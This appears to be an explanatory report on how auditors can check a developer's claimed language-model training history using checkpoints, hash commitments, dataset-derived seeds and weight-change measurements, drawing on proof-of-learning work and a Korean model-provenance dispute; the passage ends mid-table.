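# Checking a language model's claimed training history from its checkpoints and weight changes

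## What a training history is and what a verifier wants to know

A language model's training history is the computation that turned its starting numbers into the finished model. It includes which text the developer used, in what order, for how many steps and with what settings. The developer trains the model and makes a claim about this history. The verifier, which might be an auditor, a regulator, a court or another state, checks that claim. Nobody can determine this history from the finished model, so the verifier can either take the developer's word for it or ask for copies of the model saved during training and check whether they are consistent with the claim.

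### How training leaves a trail

A language model is a very large function whose adjustable numbers are called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The loss is a number that measures how badly those probabilities fit real text. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a relatively small training run by the company Gensyn, with 1.61 billion weights and 400 billion tokens of text. Over that run, the loss on text held back from training fell from 6.59 to 2.58, which means the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token rose from about 1 in 730 to about 1 in 13.

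Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the computer takes a batch of text, calculates the gradient (the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest) and moves the weights in the opposite direction. In the simplest method, the new weights are W − η·g, where W is the current weights, g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Open-1B took 80,957 steps, on batches that grew from about 3.1 million to 9.4 million tokens. Developers also vary the learning rate on a schedule. In Open-1B, it rose to 0.00045 over the first 667 steps, then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that.

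Language-model developers mostly use a more elaborate rule called Adam, or its variant AdamW. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, set out the AdamW step in four lines, which in slightly simplified notation are:

```
m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g
v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²
u = m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)
W ← (1 − η·λ)·W − η·u
```

For each weight, m is a running average of past gradients and v is a running average of their squares. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and λ is the weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero. With β₁ at 0.9, as in Open-1B, the newest gradient makes up only a tenth of m, and earlier gradients make up the rest.

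That history matters to a verifier because, as Liu and colleagues point out, two copies of a model with identical weights can take different next steps if their m and v differ. These averages are the optimizer's state, and Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that with an optimizer like Adam the saved copies should include it. Open-1B stores each weight in 2 bytes and each of that weight's two averages in 4 bytes, so the state takes up four times as much space as the weights.

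A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training, with or without the optimizer's state. Developers already save checkpoints so that they can resume training after a crash. Gensyn released one for every 100 steps. A segment is the stretch of training between two consecutive checkpoints. Its weight change is the distance between the two sets of weights, normally the Euclidean norm ‖W_i − W_(i−1)‖.

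The training record consists of the checkpoints, the data and its order, the code and the settings that the developer hands over to support the claim. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) assume that a developer may lie about the record, but only with a good chance of escaping detection. A verifier can therefore deter such a developer from lying without being certain to catch a lie, as long as the chance of catching it is high enough.

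### Four false histories

A splice is a point where the record switches from one training run to another, though the two are presented as a single run. For example, the first nine checkpoints might come from a run on the declared text, and the later ones from a second run whose early training is unreported. The motive is to hide the data used in the second run before the splice.

Undisclosed training is training on data, or for steps, that the record leaves out. For example, a developer might declare only ordinary web text but also train on code for breaking into computers. Choi and colleagues list two motives that apply here: hiding a capability from the regulator, and staying below the amount of total training that triggers oversight.

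In skipped training, the developer declares training that never took place. For example, a developer might sell a model as trained on two trillion tokens when it was trained on only one trillion. Skipping training saves money and lets the developer avoid using data that the rules require, such as examples meant to make the model safer.

In the fourth false history, a developer starts from weights that were already trained but claims to have started from random ones. For example, a company might download another firm's model, train it a little further and call the result its own. This avoids paying for most of the training, or hides how much computation went into the model. Shavit describes a variant in which a developer reports one long run as several short ones, each "initialized" where the last one ended. Starting from trained weights is normal if the developer declares it. Jia, Yaghini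 and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, accept such starts if the earlier model has its own verified record, and so on back to a random start.

A dispute in South Korea at the turn of 2026 was about this kind of claim. The company Upstage had released Solar Open 100B and said it had built the model from scratch under a state-funded programme. The head of another company, Sionic AI, accused Upstage of fine-tuning a copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. His main evidence, according to Dong-Ilbo's *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026), was a cosine similarity of 0.989 between certain normalization weights of the two models. He expected about 0.38 for unrelated models. Upstage replied that these weights start near 1.0 and stay there, so unrelated models also reach about 0.99, and that a Pearson correlation, which subtracts the average first, is near zero.

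Comparing the finished weights could not settle the matter. Critics quoted in ZDNet Korea's *뿔난 업스테이지, '솔라 오픈 100B' 中 모델 파생 의혹에 공개 검증 '맞불'* pointed out that the comparison had not examined the training process. Upstage defined "from scratch" as training from random initial weights and presented checkpoints and loss curves at a public session. 이명환 reports in *업스테이지, 中 모델 표절 논란에 정면반박…"처음부터 설계"* that the accuser's report went offline, though the accuser still maintained that Upstage had reused most of GLM's training code. The loss curves shown were still the developer's own logs, but checkpoints are stronger evidence once outsiders can run computations on them.

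Honest training histories can also contain irregularities. Engineering problems broke the Open-1B run into seven stretches, and its developers dropped ten steps after two batches with abnormally large gradients. They declared both the interruptions and the dropped steps. An interruption is therefore not evidence of a splice, and a verifier has to check whether the declared events explain what it finds in the checkpoints.

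### Why the verifier does not repeat the whole run

A verifier could train the model again from the declared start and compare the results, but this is too expensive to do routinely. Training Open-1B, a tiny model by current standards, took 48 H100 processors almost 28 days. Choi and colleagues observe that a government repeating every training run would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

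Even with unlimited money the comparison would usually fail, because two identical runs end at different weights. Computers round the result of nearly every operation on fractional numbers, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes (1000 + 4) + 4 as 1000, because each 4 is rounded away, but computes 1000 + (4 + 4) as 1010. A graphics processor splits a long sum over thousands of parallel lanes, and different hardware combines the pieces in different orders. The resulting errors are in the last digits, and each training step passes them on to the next. Jia and colleagues found that repeating a small image classifier's full training with the same starting weights and batches gave a model almost as far from the original as an independently trained one.

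How fast a small difference grows depends on where in training it occurs. Liu and colleagues changed the weights of a 76.8-million-weight model by a relative 10⁻⁵ and then continued training with the same batches. From a sensitive checkpoint, 35.7% of the model's top predictions had changed after 200 steps, while the loss on held-out text barely moved. From a less sensitive checkpoint in the same run, only 1 to 1.5% of predictions differed even after 1,000 steps. They introduced these differences deliberately, so the figures do not measure ordinary hardware noise, but they do show that a matching loss curve is poor evidence that a repeated run has arrived at the same model.

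To remove the noise, Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum on all supported hardware. They report that anyone can replay a single step of Open-1B and get the published result bit for bit, which they say earlier open releases do not allow. This is a company's account of its own system. Replaying the entire run on one machine is still infeasible, so they propose dividing the steps among many independent auditors.

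For ordinary runs, the verifier can limit the effect of noise by re-running selected segments of training. The verifier loads a reported checkpoint, trains on the declared data up to the next one, and compares the resulting weights with the reported ones. Each segment starts from reported weights, so noise builds up only within that segment.

### Three proposals

Jia and colleagues introduced this method in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning, with ownership disputes as one of its main uses. When two parties claim the same model, a thief has only the final weights, while the real owner also has a record of the training that produced them. The verifier first checks the origin of the starting weights, then re-runs the segments with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data. Jia and colleagues argued that faking such a record would take at least as much computation as honest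 training, so a thief would gain nothing by it. *SciCheck* (2026), a system built on the same idea, acknowledges that later researchers constructed false logs that pass the check with less computation than honest training.

Shavit applied the idea to rules on large training runs, including rules a government imposes on its own companies and rules states might agree on with each other. His proof-of-training-transcript is part of a wider scheme for monitoring computing hardware, in which the record has to explain snapshots of weights logged by the chips. This is harder than settling ownership because the developer did the real training and knows the true history, and a state or large company might willingly spend twice the cost of the run to hide a violation. Shavit sees one advantage for the verifier in that the developer must commit to a record without knowing which tests will follow. Verifiers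 can keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

Later in 2023 Shavit, with Choi and Duvenaud, narrowed the problem to the training data and called it proof-of-training-data. They tested their methods on a 124-million-weight GPT-2 that they trained themselves, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to one billion weights. These models are small, and they present their tests as heuristics and a first proposal, not proven to withstand every attack. Work continues on the problems they left open. *Training Witnesses* (2026), for instance, aims to establish that a developer did not use a given piece of data, which is harder than showing that the developer did.

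### Faithfulness and uniqueness

Choi and colleagues state the verifier's goal as limits on two error rates. The probability of rejecting an honest record should be at most δ₁, and the probability of accepting any false record that a developer could feasibly compute should be at most δ₂, where both limits are far below one half.

Faithfulness concerns whether the reported checkpoints came from the declared training. If they could not have come from the declared data and settings, the verifier should be able to detect this. Splices, undisclosed training and skipped training all break faithfulness because each leaves a segment of the record that the declared training does not reproduce.

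Uniqueness means that the developer cannot find a second dataset and settings that would honestly lead to the same final weights through a valid series of checkpoints, even with plenty of time to search. Re-execution cannot detect a failure of uniqueness, because every segment would reproduce correctly. In the simplest case, the developer presents the finished weights as the "random" start and declares no training after it. In a less extreme case, the developer starts from weights that are already trained and presents them as random. All the declared steps may then be real, and only the claim about the first checkpoint is false. Uniqueness must therefore come from rules about which runs are acceptable, especially rules for how the developer obtains the starting weights and the data order.

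A verifier who looks closely at only part of a run to save compute will almost certainly miss a difference of a few items between the declared dataset and the real one. Choi and colleagues accept this. Their verifier can hope to learn whether a substantial part of the declared history is wrong.

### The order of the work

The protocol that Choi and colleagues sketch runs from cheap checks on everything to expensive checks on a few segments:

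1. The verifier confirms that the last checkpoint is the model in question, and recomputes the starting weights and data order from a seed that depends on the dataset. This works best if the developer has published a commitment beforehand, a cryptographic hash that fixes a file without revealing it. A wrong starting point is enough to reject the record.
2. For every segment, the verifier compares the weight change with those of neighbouring segments and looks for jumps in the loss on held-out text. A memorization test then checks whether the checkpoint fits the data it has just been trained on better than comparable data it has not seen. With a sample of 1% of the data, the seed check and the memorization tests together cost about 1.3% of the original training.
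3. Segments that look wrong go on a list for re-execution. The verifier adds others at random, since a fault present in every segment would make none of them stand out.
4. The verifier re-executes the listed segments and measures the reproduction error, the distance between the recomputed and the reported end of the segment. If it exceeds the tolerance set for hardware noise, further repeats show whether the reported checkpoint really lies outside the normal spread.
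5. If every segment on the list passes, the verifier accepts the record. If one fails, the verifier has strong evidence of a false record and investigates further.

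## Securing the record before and during training

Every step of this protocol depends on files that only the developer has, and some of them are permanently lost if the developer does not save them at the time. So before training starts, the verifier and the developer have to agree on what to save, how often, and how the developer will show that the saved files have not changed since.

### What the record contains

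The verifier needs to ask for:

- The weights at each checkpoint. The weight-change curve, the loss on held-out text and the memorization tests all start from these.
- The optimizer's state. Without the running averages m and v, the verifier cannot take the same next step as the developer. *PDE-OBS* (2026), a benchmark for models of physical systems, warns that its weights-only files are enough to run a model but not to resume its full training.
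- The data and its order. The same documents in a different order lead to different weights, so Jia and colleagues require a list of which items went into each batch, with a hash of those items.
- The code, including the loss function and whatever turned raw text into batches.
- The learning-rate schedule and other settings. A verifier who does not know the schedule cannot tell a planned jump in the weight-change curve from a suspicious one.
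- The random seeds, and the state of the random-number generators at each checkpoint, if training used any randomness beyond the data order.
- The hardware and software versions. These determine the order in which the machine adds numbers, and so how closely a repeat can match.
- A log of restarts, dropped batches and changes made by hand. Without it, an honest interruption like those in Open-1B looks the same as a concealed one.

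This is nearly everything a developer would want to keep secret. Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier might hold only hashes of the data and weights, while the files themselves go to an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust. They leave the design of this arrangement to others.

### Hashes and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 32 bytes long for SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, a file that differs in one bit gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish a checkpoint's hash today and show the checkpoint to a verifier a year later. If the verifier hashes the file and gets the published hash, the file has not changed since the hash was published.

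A long run produces thousands of files, and a Merkle tree reduces all their hashes to one. With four files and a hash function H, it works like this:

```
h1 = H(file 1)   h2 = H(file 2)   h3 = H(file 3)   h4 = H(file 4)
h12 = H(h1, h2)                   h34 = H(h3, h4)
root = H(h12, h34)
```

The developer publishes only the root. To prove later that file 3 was in the tree, the developer gives the verifier file 3, h4 and h12. The verifier hashes file 3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and checks that the result matches the published root. The other three files stay private. Doubling the number of files adds one hash to the proof, so a tree of about a million files needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

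In *SciCheck*, the developer builds one tree per epoch (one full pass through the data) and records its root on a public ledger. The tree covers the weights, the optimizer's state, the order of the batches and the state behind any random changes to the training images. The experiments did not implement the ledger, and the largest model had about 500,000 weights. A language model that sees most of its data only once would need trees at a different interval, such as every thousand steps.

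In Jia and colleagues' scheme, the developer also encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it and has it timestamped or published. A thief who copies the published record then cannot claim to have been first. The developer can keep the training data until the verifier asks for particular batches, as long as the record already contains their hashes. Without those hashes, a developer could submit checkpoints first and then look for data that seems to explain them.

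The verifier sees more of the dataset when training makes more passes over it. If the verifier checks a fraction f of the steps in each of E passes, it sees an expected 1 − (1 − f)^E of the dataset, according to Jia and colleagues' formula. For f = 5%, that is 5% of the data after one pass and almost all of it after the 200 passes they used for their image classifiers. Language-model developers usually make far fewer passes, so they would reveal much less.

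### Why the date of the commitment matters

A developer that hands over its record only after training has had months to revise it and may already know what the verifier will ask. Publishing a root every few hours forces the developer to commit to each part of the history before the next part exists. To report a false history, it would have to prepare the false files during the real run, without knowing which segments the verifier will later pick at random.

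Dated roots also limit how much training could have happened between them. Open-1B averaged about 2,900 steps a day, so publishing a root for each checkpoint would have meant about 29 roots a day. An unexplained two-day gap would then have left time for about 5,800 extra steps on the same machines. This is only a rough guide, because the developer might own other machines and because equipment failures can also cause gaps of several days.

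A commitment fixes a file, but a developer can commit to an invented checkpoint as easily as to a real one. Although publishing the commitment early prevents the developer from changing the claimed training history later, the verifier still has to test whether that history is true.

### The continuity check

Suppose the developer commits to each segment separately, with one file for its start and another for its end. The verifier then needs to know that these segments belong to one chain. For every segment i, it checks that

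hash(end of segment i) = hash(start of segment i + 1)

and that the hash of the last end matches the released model. *SciCheck* does not yet include this check, and without it a developer could commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another. The check needs only the committed hashes, so it costs almost nothing.

The optimizer's state should pass the same test as the weights. In *SciCheck*, the developer saves that state at the start of a segment but only the weights at its end, so the verifier cannot check that the state at the start of one segment came from the training before it. The verifier can fix this by asking for the state at both ends of each segment.

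Even if the developer recorded the chain honestly, it may not match the released model, because developers rarely release exactly the file that training produced. PDE-OBS stripped the optimizer's state and identifying details from its checkpoints before publication. This changed the hashes, so the release includes lists that match each original hash to the new one. A simpler precaution is to hash the weights and the optimizer's state separately from the beginning. If the developer also converts the weights to a shorter number format for release, the verifier can repeat the conversion and hash the result.

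The released model may also not be the last one trained. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-weight model released from step 5,161, although training continued to step 5,184. Its family began with a 2-billion-weight model, and each larger model was grown from a checkpoint of a smaller one. A verifier would need each enlargement declared as a step it can repeat, because the files before and after have different hashes. The developers confirmed the identity of the three smaller public models by comparing file sizes with published parameter counts, which agreed to within 0.004%. This is weak evidence, because all checkpoints of a model have practically the same size, whereas a hash would have identified the right one.

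Passing the continuity check shows only that the chain is unbroken, so a spliced record can pass. The segment across the splice starts with the last file from one run and ends with the first file from the other. The next segment starts with that same file, so every hash matches. The verifier has to examine the weights to tell whether training on the declared data leads from one file to the other.

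### How often to save a checkpoint

Frequent checkpoints make every later test more precise, but they take up a lot of space. A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each needs 140 GB per copy. Training with Adam commonly also stores 12 bytes of optimizer state per weight: a 4-byte copy of the weight, for precision, and 4 bytes for each of Adam's two running averages. That adds 840 GB, so a full checkpoint takes 980 GB and a hundred take 98 TB.

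For a run of 100,000 steps, the choices look like this:

| Checkpoints kept | Steps per segment | Storage | Cost of re-running one segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 full | 5,000 | 19.6 TB | 5% of the run |
| 100 full | 1,000 | 98 TB | 1% of the run |
| 1,000 full | 100 | 980 TB | 0.1% of the run |
| 1,000 with weights, 100 of them also with optimizer state | 100 for weight changes, 1,000 for re-running | 224 TB | 1% of the run |

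The last row is often a sensible compromise. The verifier can compute a detailed weight-change curve for the whole run from the weights alone, and can re-run any stretch from the nearest full checkpoint.

Longer segments make undeclared training easier to hide, because the verifier sees only the checkpoints at the two ends. Fifty undeclared steps are 5% of a 1,000-step segment but 0.5% of a 10,000-step segment. In Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, each segment covered about 490 million tokens, so 5% of a segment was about 25 million tokens. If a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens and keeps 100 checkpoints, 5% of a segment is 5 billion tokens, more than half of what that GPT-2 model was trained on in total.

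Hardware noise also has longer to build up in a long segment. When Jia and colleagues repeated single steps of their smaller image classifier, the error was about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated the entire run, it was 95.5%. Saving once per epoch, or every 390 steps, kept the error well below 95.5%, and many developers save that often anyway. But a spacing measured in steps of a small image classifier can't be assumed to work for a large language model, so the verifier should measure the noise on the actual model before agreeing to a spacing.

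After committing to the files, the developer can save space by deleting some of them. In *SciCheck*, the verifier picks segments at random after each commitment, and the developer keeps those and deletes the rest. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. It suits a verifier who relies on re-execution, but it leaves too few weights for a complete weight-change curve. If the developer computes the weight changes before deleting the files, the results are only another claim by the developer.

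Choi and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, starting with widely spaced checkpoints and adding detail only where the verifier needs it. The developer would re-run a suspicious segment on its own machines, save checkpoints closer together, and let the verifier apply all the tests to them. This could repeat until the segments are small enough for the verifier to re-run. Because the new checkpoints come from a re-run, they lack the advantage of a commitment made during the original training.

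### Checking that the starting weights are random

An unbroken chain is of little use if its first link is false. Developers usually draw random starting weights from a normal or uniform distribution whose width depends on the size of the layer. Jia and colleagues check this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far a set of numbers departs from a claimed distribution:

D = max over x of |F_n(x) − F(x)|

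Here F_n(x) is the share of the layer's n weights that are at most x, and F(x) is the share that the claimed distribution predicts. At a significance level of 1%, a large layer fails if D exceeds about 1.63/√n. For a layer of one million weights, the limit is about 0.0016, so even a slight change in the distribution's overall shape makes the layer fail.

They applied the test to every layer during the first steps of training. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, failed after 7 updates on average, and the larger ResNet-50 failed after one. Both models were still barely better than guessing at that point. ResNet-20 classified 10.5% of images correctly, where chance gives 10%. The test can therefore catch starting weights that have had almost no training, at least in these models. A language model would probably need more updates before it failed, because the learning rate usually starts near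 zero and the first steps hardly move the weights.

A verifier that tests each layer's initial weights has to allow for the number of layers. If a model has 50 independent layers and each is tested at the 1% level, an honest initialization will fail at least one test about 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of layers, corrects for this. Jia and colleagues recommend it only for layers that are not initialized independently, but the problem arises either way. Some weights start at a fixed value, like the normalization weights in the Solar Open dispute, which began near 1.0, and the verifier can compare those with the declared value.

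The more serious weakness is that the test checks only the overall distribution of the weights, so it can show that they look random but not that the developer drew them at random. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a dishonest developer could choose convenient starting weights and still pass such checks. Jia and colleagues restrict developers to a public list of initialization methods. This prevents developers from inventing a distribution to fit their weights, but they could still choose weights that fit a listed one.

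If the developer declares an earlier model as the starting point, the chance of accepting the whole history is the product of the chances of accepting each record. If each honest record passes 95% of the time, a chain of three passes only about 86% of the time. A verifier who expects long chains therefore needs a low false alarm rate for each record.

### A seed that depends on the dataset

Choi and colleagues avoid the question of whether the start looks random by taking the choice away from the developer. Computers produce "random" numbers from a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. They compute the seed s from the training data:

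s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand)

The developer hashes each item in the dataset, joins the hashes end to end, appends a 32-bit number of its own choosing, and hashes the result to get a seed. One public random number generator uses the seed to set the starting weights, and another uses it to set the order of the data. The developer leaves the last items in that order out of training so that they can be used in later tests. To repeat these steps and check that the first checkpoint has the right starting weights, the verifier needs the hashes of the data but not the data itself.

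The number s_rand lets developers run several experiments on the same data. It allows about 4.3 billion seeds, but each produces unrelated initial weights and data order, so a developer can find a particular combination only by trying seeds one after another.

Deriving the random seed from the final dataset prevents a developer from choosing starting weights close to those of the finished model. It also prevents the developer from choosing the data or its order to push the weights in a desired direction, because the starting weights and the order do not exist until the dataset is final. It also ties the checkpoints to one dataset. If the developer later removes even one document from the declared data, the seed changes, which changes the starting weights and the position of every remaining document. A memorization test can then detect that the recorded checkpoints no longer fit the declared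 order, if the developer saved at least two checkpoints per epoch.

The scheme has limits. A developer can follow the declared order exactly and still mix undeclared batches in between, which the verifier has to detect by other means. The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The hash function behaves like a perfect source of randomness. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that no real function does, and leave the search for a better foundation to future work.
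- The developer knows the dataset before training. If data arrives in large batches, it can compute a new seed for each, but this does not work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its data as it goes.
- Nobody can construct data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction whatever their current values are. Choi and colleagues know of no such method.
- Different random starts lead to finished models that are far apart. Otherwise a developer could take an approved start, train on different data, and still arrive near the model it wants to explain.

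Choi and colleagues base their argument for the last assumption on symmetry. The units in a hidden layer of a neural network can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. A layer of only 10 units has about 3.6 million such arrangements, and a real model has far more. Random starts are equally likely to lead to any of them, so a developer would have to try an impossible number of seeds to land near one particular set of weights. The argument fails for simple linear models, where every start leads to nearly the same result. It also requires the different arrangements to be far apart, which Choi and colleagues assume but do not prove.

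Developers must adopt the scheme before training. For a model already trained without it, the verifier can use only the weaker statistical test.

### Which models have a public record

Most developers publish far less than this. Ul Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, examined the documentation of 41 model releases from 17 families against 24 criteria. For 27 releases, the developers had published the weights but little of what went into training, and none of these met the criteria for reproducible data or access to the training code. The other 14, including Pythia, Amber, Apertus and three generations of OLMo, met both. The audit covers selected models and scores what developers wrote, without trying to reproduce any training.

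Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is still one of the most useful collections of checkpoints. Its developers published the exact order of its training data, which is why Choi and colleagues could test their methods on it. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses Pythia checkpoints from steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at wider intervals up to step 143,000. The early checkpoints are valuable because the weights change quickly at the start of training.

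The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), have much longer records. Ai2's *Olmo 3* promises "full traceability back to training data", and Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by a member of the team, lists data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs as released. The first of Olmo 3's three training stages ran to step 1,413,814, and some public checkpoints are at most 1,000 steps apart. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares model families and could use checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart for OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Pythia, and LLM360's Amber and Crystal models.

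Some public checkpoint chains branch. According to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), the smallest OLMo 2 model trained for 1,907,359 steps on four trillion tokens and then continued in three separate branches. A verifier needs to run the continuity check along each branch and know how the developer produced the released model from the branches.

Other recent releases disclose their data but give less detail about the training path. The developers of Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model family, made all the training datasets available, but *Apertus 1.5* (2026) mentions only "major intermediate checkpoints". The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints from every major stage of training, with the data mixtures and code. But if a whole stage is a single segment, a verifier cannot use the weight-change curve to find a splice inside it. Gensyn's Open-1B, by contrast, has closely spaced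 checkpoints.

The gaps are often in the facts that regulators would ask about first. Only two of the 41 releases met the criterion for reporting the computation used in the final training run. Olmo 3 had the same total score as OLMo 2, but it lost credit for reporting computation and for naming the models it depends on. Ul Islam and Zaman caution that a lost point does not mean anyone withdrew information, since some reports gave figures without enough detail to qualify. Smaller omissions can also leave gaps in the sequence of checkpoints. For an Olmo 3 variant trained by reinforcement learning, *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) could not place the final checkpoint on the time axis because its step number is documented only as later than 1,900.

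A perfect score in the audit would still leave the record incomplete, because the criteria cover data, computation and methods but not the optimizer's state, a log of restarts or hashes published during training. Anyone can hash a public checkpoint now and prove later that it has not changed since, but only the developer could have hashed it while the run was still going.

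## Measuring weight changes and knowing what honest training looks like

Once the developer has committed to its checkpoints, the verifier can subtract each one from the next to see how far the weights moved. The verifier can do this for the whole run without repeating any training. Interpreting the result is harder, because in honest training the weights move much further in some stages than in others, and ordinary engineering events can make a segment stand out.

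### Four measurements

The verifier loads two consecutive checkpoints, confirms that they contain the same tensors (the matrices and vectors that hold the weights), converts them to numbers of at least 4 bytes and subtracts. If Δ_i stands for W_i − W_(i−1) and t for one tensor, the measurements are:

```
weight change   ‖Δ_i‖ = √(sum of the squares of all entries of Δ_i)
per tensor      ‖Δ_i,t‖, the same sum over tensor t alone
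relative        ‖Δ_i,t‖ / ‖W_(i−1),t‖
cosine          (Δ_i · Δ_(i+1)) / (‖Δ_i‖ · ‖Δ_(i+1)‖)
```

If only two weights moved, one by 0.3 and the other by 0.4, the weight change would be 0.5, the square root of 0.3² + 0.4². Measuring weight changes mostly involves reading files. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) analysed the published Pythia checkpoints without graphics processors. Their copies of the 1.4-billion-weight model's checkpoints took up 436 GB.

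The whole-model figure is the natural place to start, but large tensors dominate it. In the 70-million-weight Pythia model, 73% of the weights are in the two embedding matrices, the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Biases and normalization weights make up 0.06%. If a tensor contributes 1% of the squared weight change and its own change doubles, the whole-model figure rises by only 1.5%, which is easy to miss. Measuring each tensor separately would show the doubling, so it can reveal training that affected only part of the model.

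The relative measure puts tensors of different sizes on one scale. A change of 0.5 is large for a tensor with norm 2 and negligible for one with norm 200. To combine tensors without letting the embeddings dominate, the verifier can borrow a formula that Liu and colleagues used to compare a disturbed run with the original:

R² = (1/L) · Σ_t RMS(Δ_t)² / (RMS(W_t)² + f²)

L is the number of tensors, RMS is the square root of the mean squared entry, and f = 10⁻¹² prevents division by zero. Each tensor counts equally, so a short bias vector has as much influence on R as a large matrix. Biases often start at zero, which makes their relative changes enormous at the beginning of training. The verifier should therefore use R alongside the plain weight change.

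Unlike the other three, the cosine measures direction. It is 1 if two successive changes point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Two random directions in a space of 70 million weights typically have a cosine of about 0.0001 in magnitude, so even 0.05 is far larger than chance would produce.

A mistake in the Pythia release shows why the direction of weight changes matters as well as their size. Wang and colleagues found that the file published as step 116,000 of the 1-billion-weight model contains weights from a different run, while the checkpoints at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are close to each other. The weight changes into and out of step 116,000 would therefore both be large, and the cosine between them must be near −1 because the second change undoes the first. This pattern points to one wrong file in an otherwise continuous run,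 whereas a splice produces one large change that is not reversed.

### How the weight change grows with the number of steps

Let u be the length of one update (in the AdamW formula, the same letter stood for a vector). If k updates d₁, …, d_k make up a segment, the squared weight change is

‖d₁ + … + d_k‖² = k·u² + 2 · (sum of d_i · d_j over all pairs)

If the updates are uncorrelated, the products in the second term average out to zero and the weight change is u·√k. If all updates point the same way, each of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs contributes u², the total is k²·u², and the weight change is u·k. When the average cosine between pairs is c, the result lies between the two:

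‖Δ‖ = u · √(k + k(k − 1)·c)

With k = 1,000 updates of size u = 0.01, the total weight change has size 0.32 if the updates are uncorrelated and 10 if they are perfectly aligned. An average cosine of only 0.01 between updates raises the total from 0.32 to 1.05, because there are almost half a million pairs.

The gap between the two extremes widens with longer segments. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart after the early ones, while those of the open model SmolLM3 are 40,000 steps apart, or about 94 billion tokens. At 40,000 steps, the extremes for u = 0.01 are 2 and 400. The verifier also has to know k. LLM360 numbers Amber's checkpoints from 0 to 359 instead of by training step, so the verifier needs the developer's documentation to convert those numbers to steps.

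Adam's updates are correlated even when the gradients are pure noise, because each update reuses a running average of past gradients. With β₁ = 0.9, updates j steps apart have a correlation of 0.9^j. These correlations multiply the squared distance by 1 + 2·(0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 19, and so the distance by about 4.4. In the example, this raises the distance from 0.32 to about 1.4.

Measurements on real language models suggest that beyond 1,000 steps, most weights behave more like the uncorrelated case. Wang and colleagues checked whether each weight in the smaller Pythia models moved in the same direction during one 1,000-step segment as over the next five segments combined. Unrelated movements would agree half the time. In the weight matrices, agreement fell as low as 42.6% in the 70-million-weight model and 42.4% in the 160-million-weight model. Later segments therefore partly undo earlier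 ones, so the distance probably grows slightly more slowly than √k. In image classifiers trained under eight different conditions, the same agreement score had a rank correlation of 0.978 with how directly the weights travelled.

A second measurement supports this. It used the attention matrices, which relate tokens to one another, in the 70-million-weight model around step 20,000. Only about 9% of the length of their movement over the next five segments lay along the main directions of their movement over the previous five. Random movement would give about 1%, so earlier movement has some influence on later movement, but nearly all the movement is in new directions. Biases and normalization weights kept their direction more than the matrices did at all 123 checkpoints examined in each of six model sizes, so the distance these weights travel should grow faster with k.

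These measurements start at a spacing of 1,000 steps and don't show how single updates combine inside a segment. For that, the verifier would have to re-run a segment and record every update. For longer stretches, it can estimate the growth rate p from three consecutive checkpoints:

p = log₂(‖W_(i+2) − W_i‖ / ‖W_(i+1) − W_i‖)

Uncorrelated segments give p = 0.5, aligned ones give p = 1, and a value below 0.5 means the second segment partly reversed the first. The estimate works best when the learning rate hardly changes between the two segments.

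### The expected shape of the curve

Each AdamW step changes the weights W by −η·(a + λ·W), where η is the learning rate, a is Adam's averaged and rescaled gradient, and λ is the weight-decay coefficient. Both terms are multiplied by η, so the weight change should roughly follow the learning-rate schedule.

Adam makes this relationship closer than plain gradient descent does, because dividing by √v̂ removes the scale of the gradients. Gradients ten times larger eventually give the same update. With β₁ = 0.9, a typical entry of a has a size of about 0.23 if the gradients are pure noise and 1 if they never change. For Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 model, with 124 million weights and a peak learning rate of 0.0006, one update at the peak should therefore have a length of about 1.5 to 6.7. The value of 0.01 used above is only for easy arithmetic.

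Their learning rate rose linearly for 2,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak by step 18,000. If the weight change were exactly proportional to the learning rate, the curve would look like this:

| Segment | Steps | Average learning rate | Expected weight change (segment 3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1,000 | 0.00015 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1,000–2,000 | 0.00045 | 0.75 |
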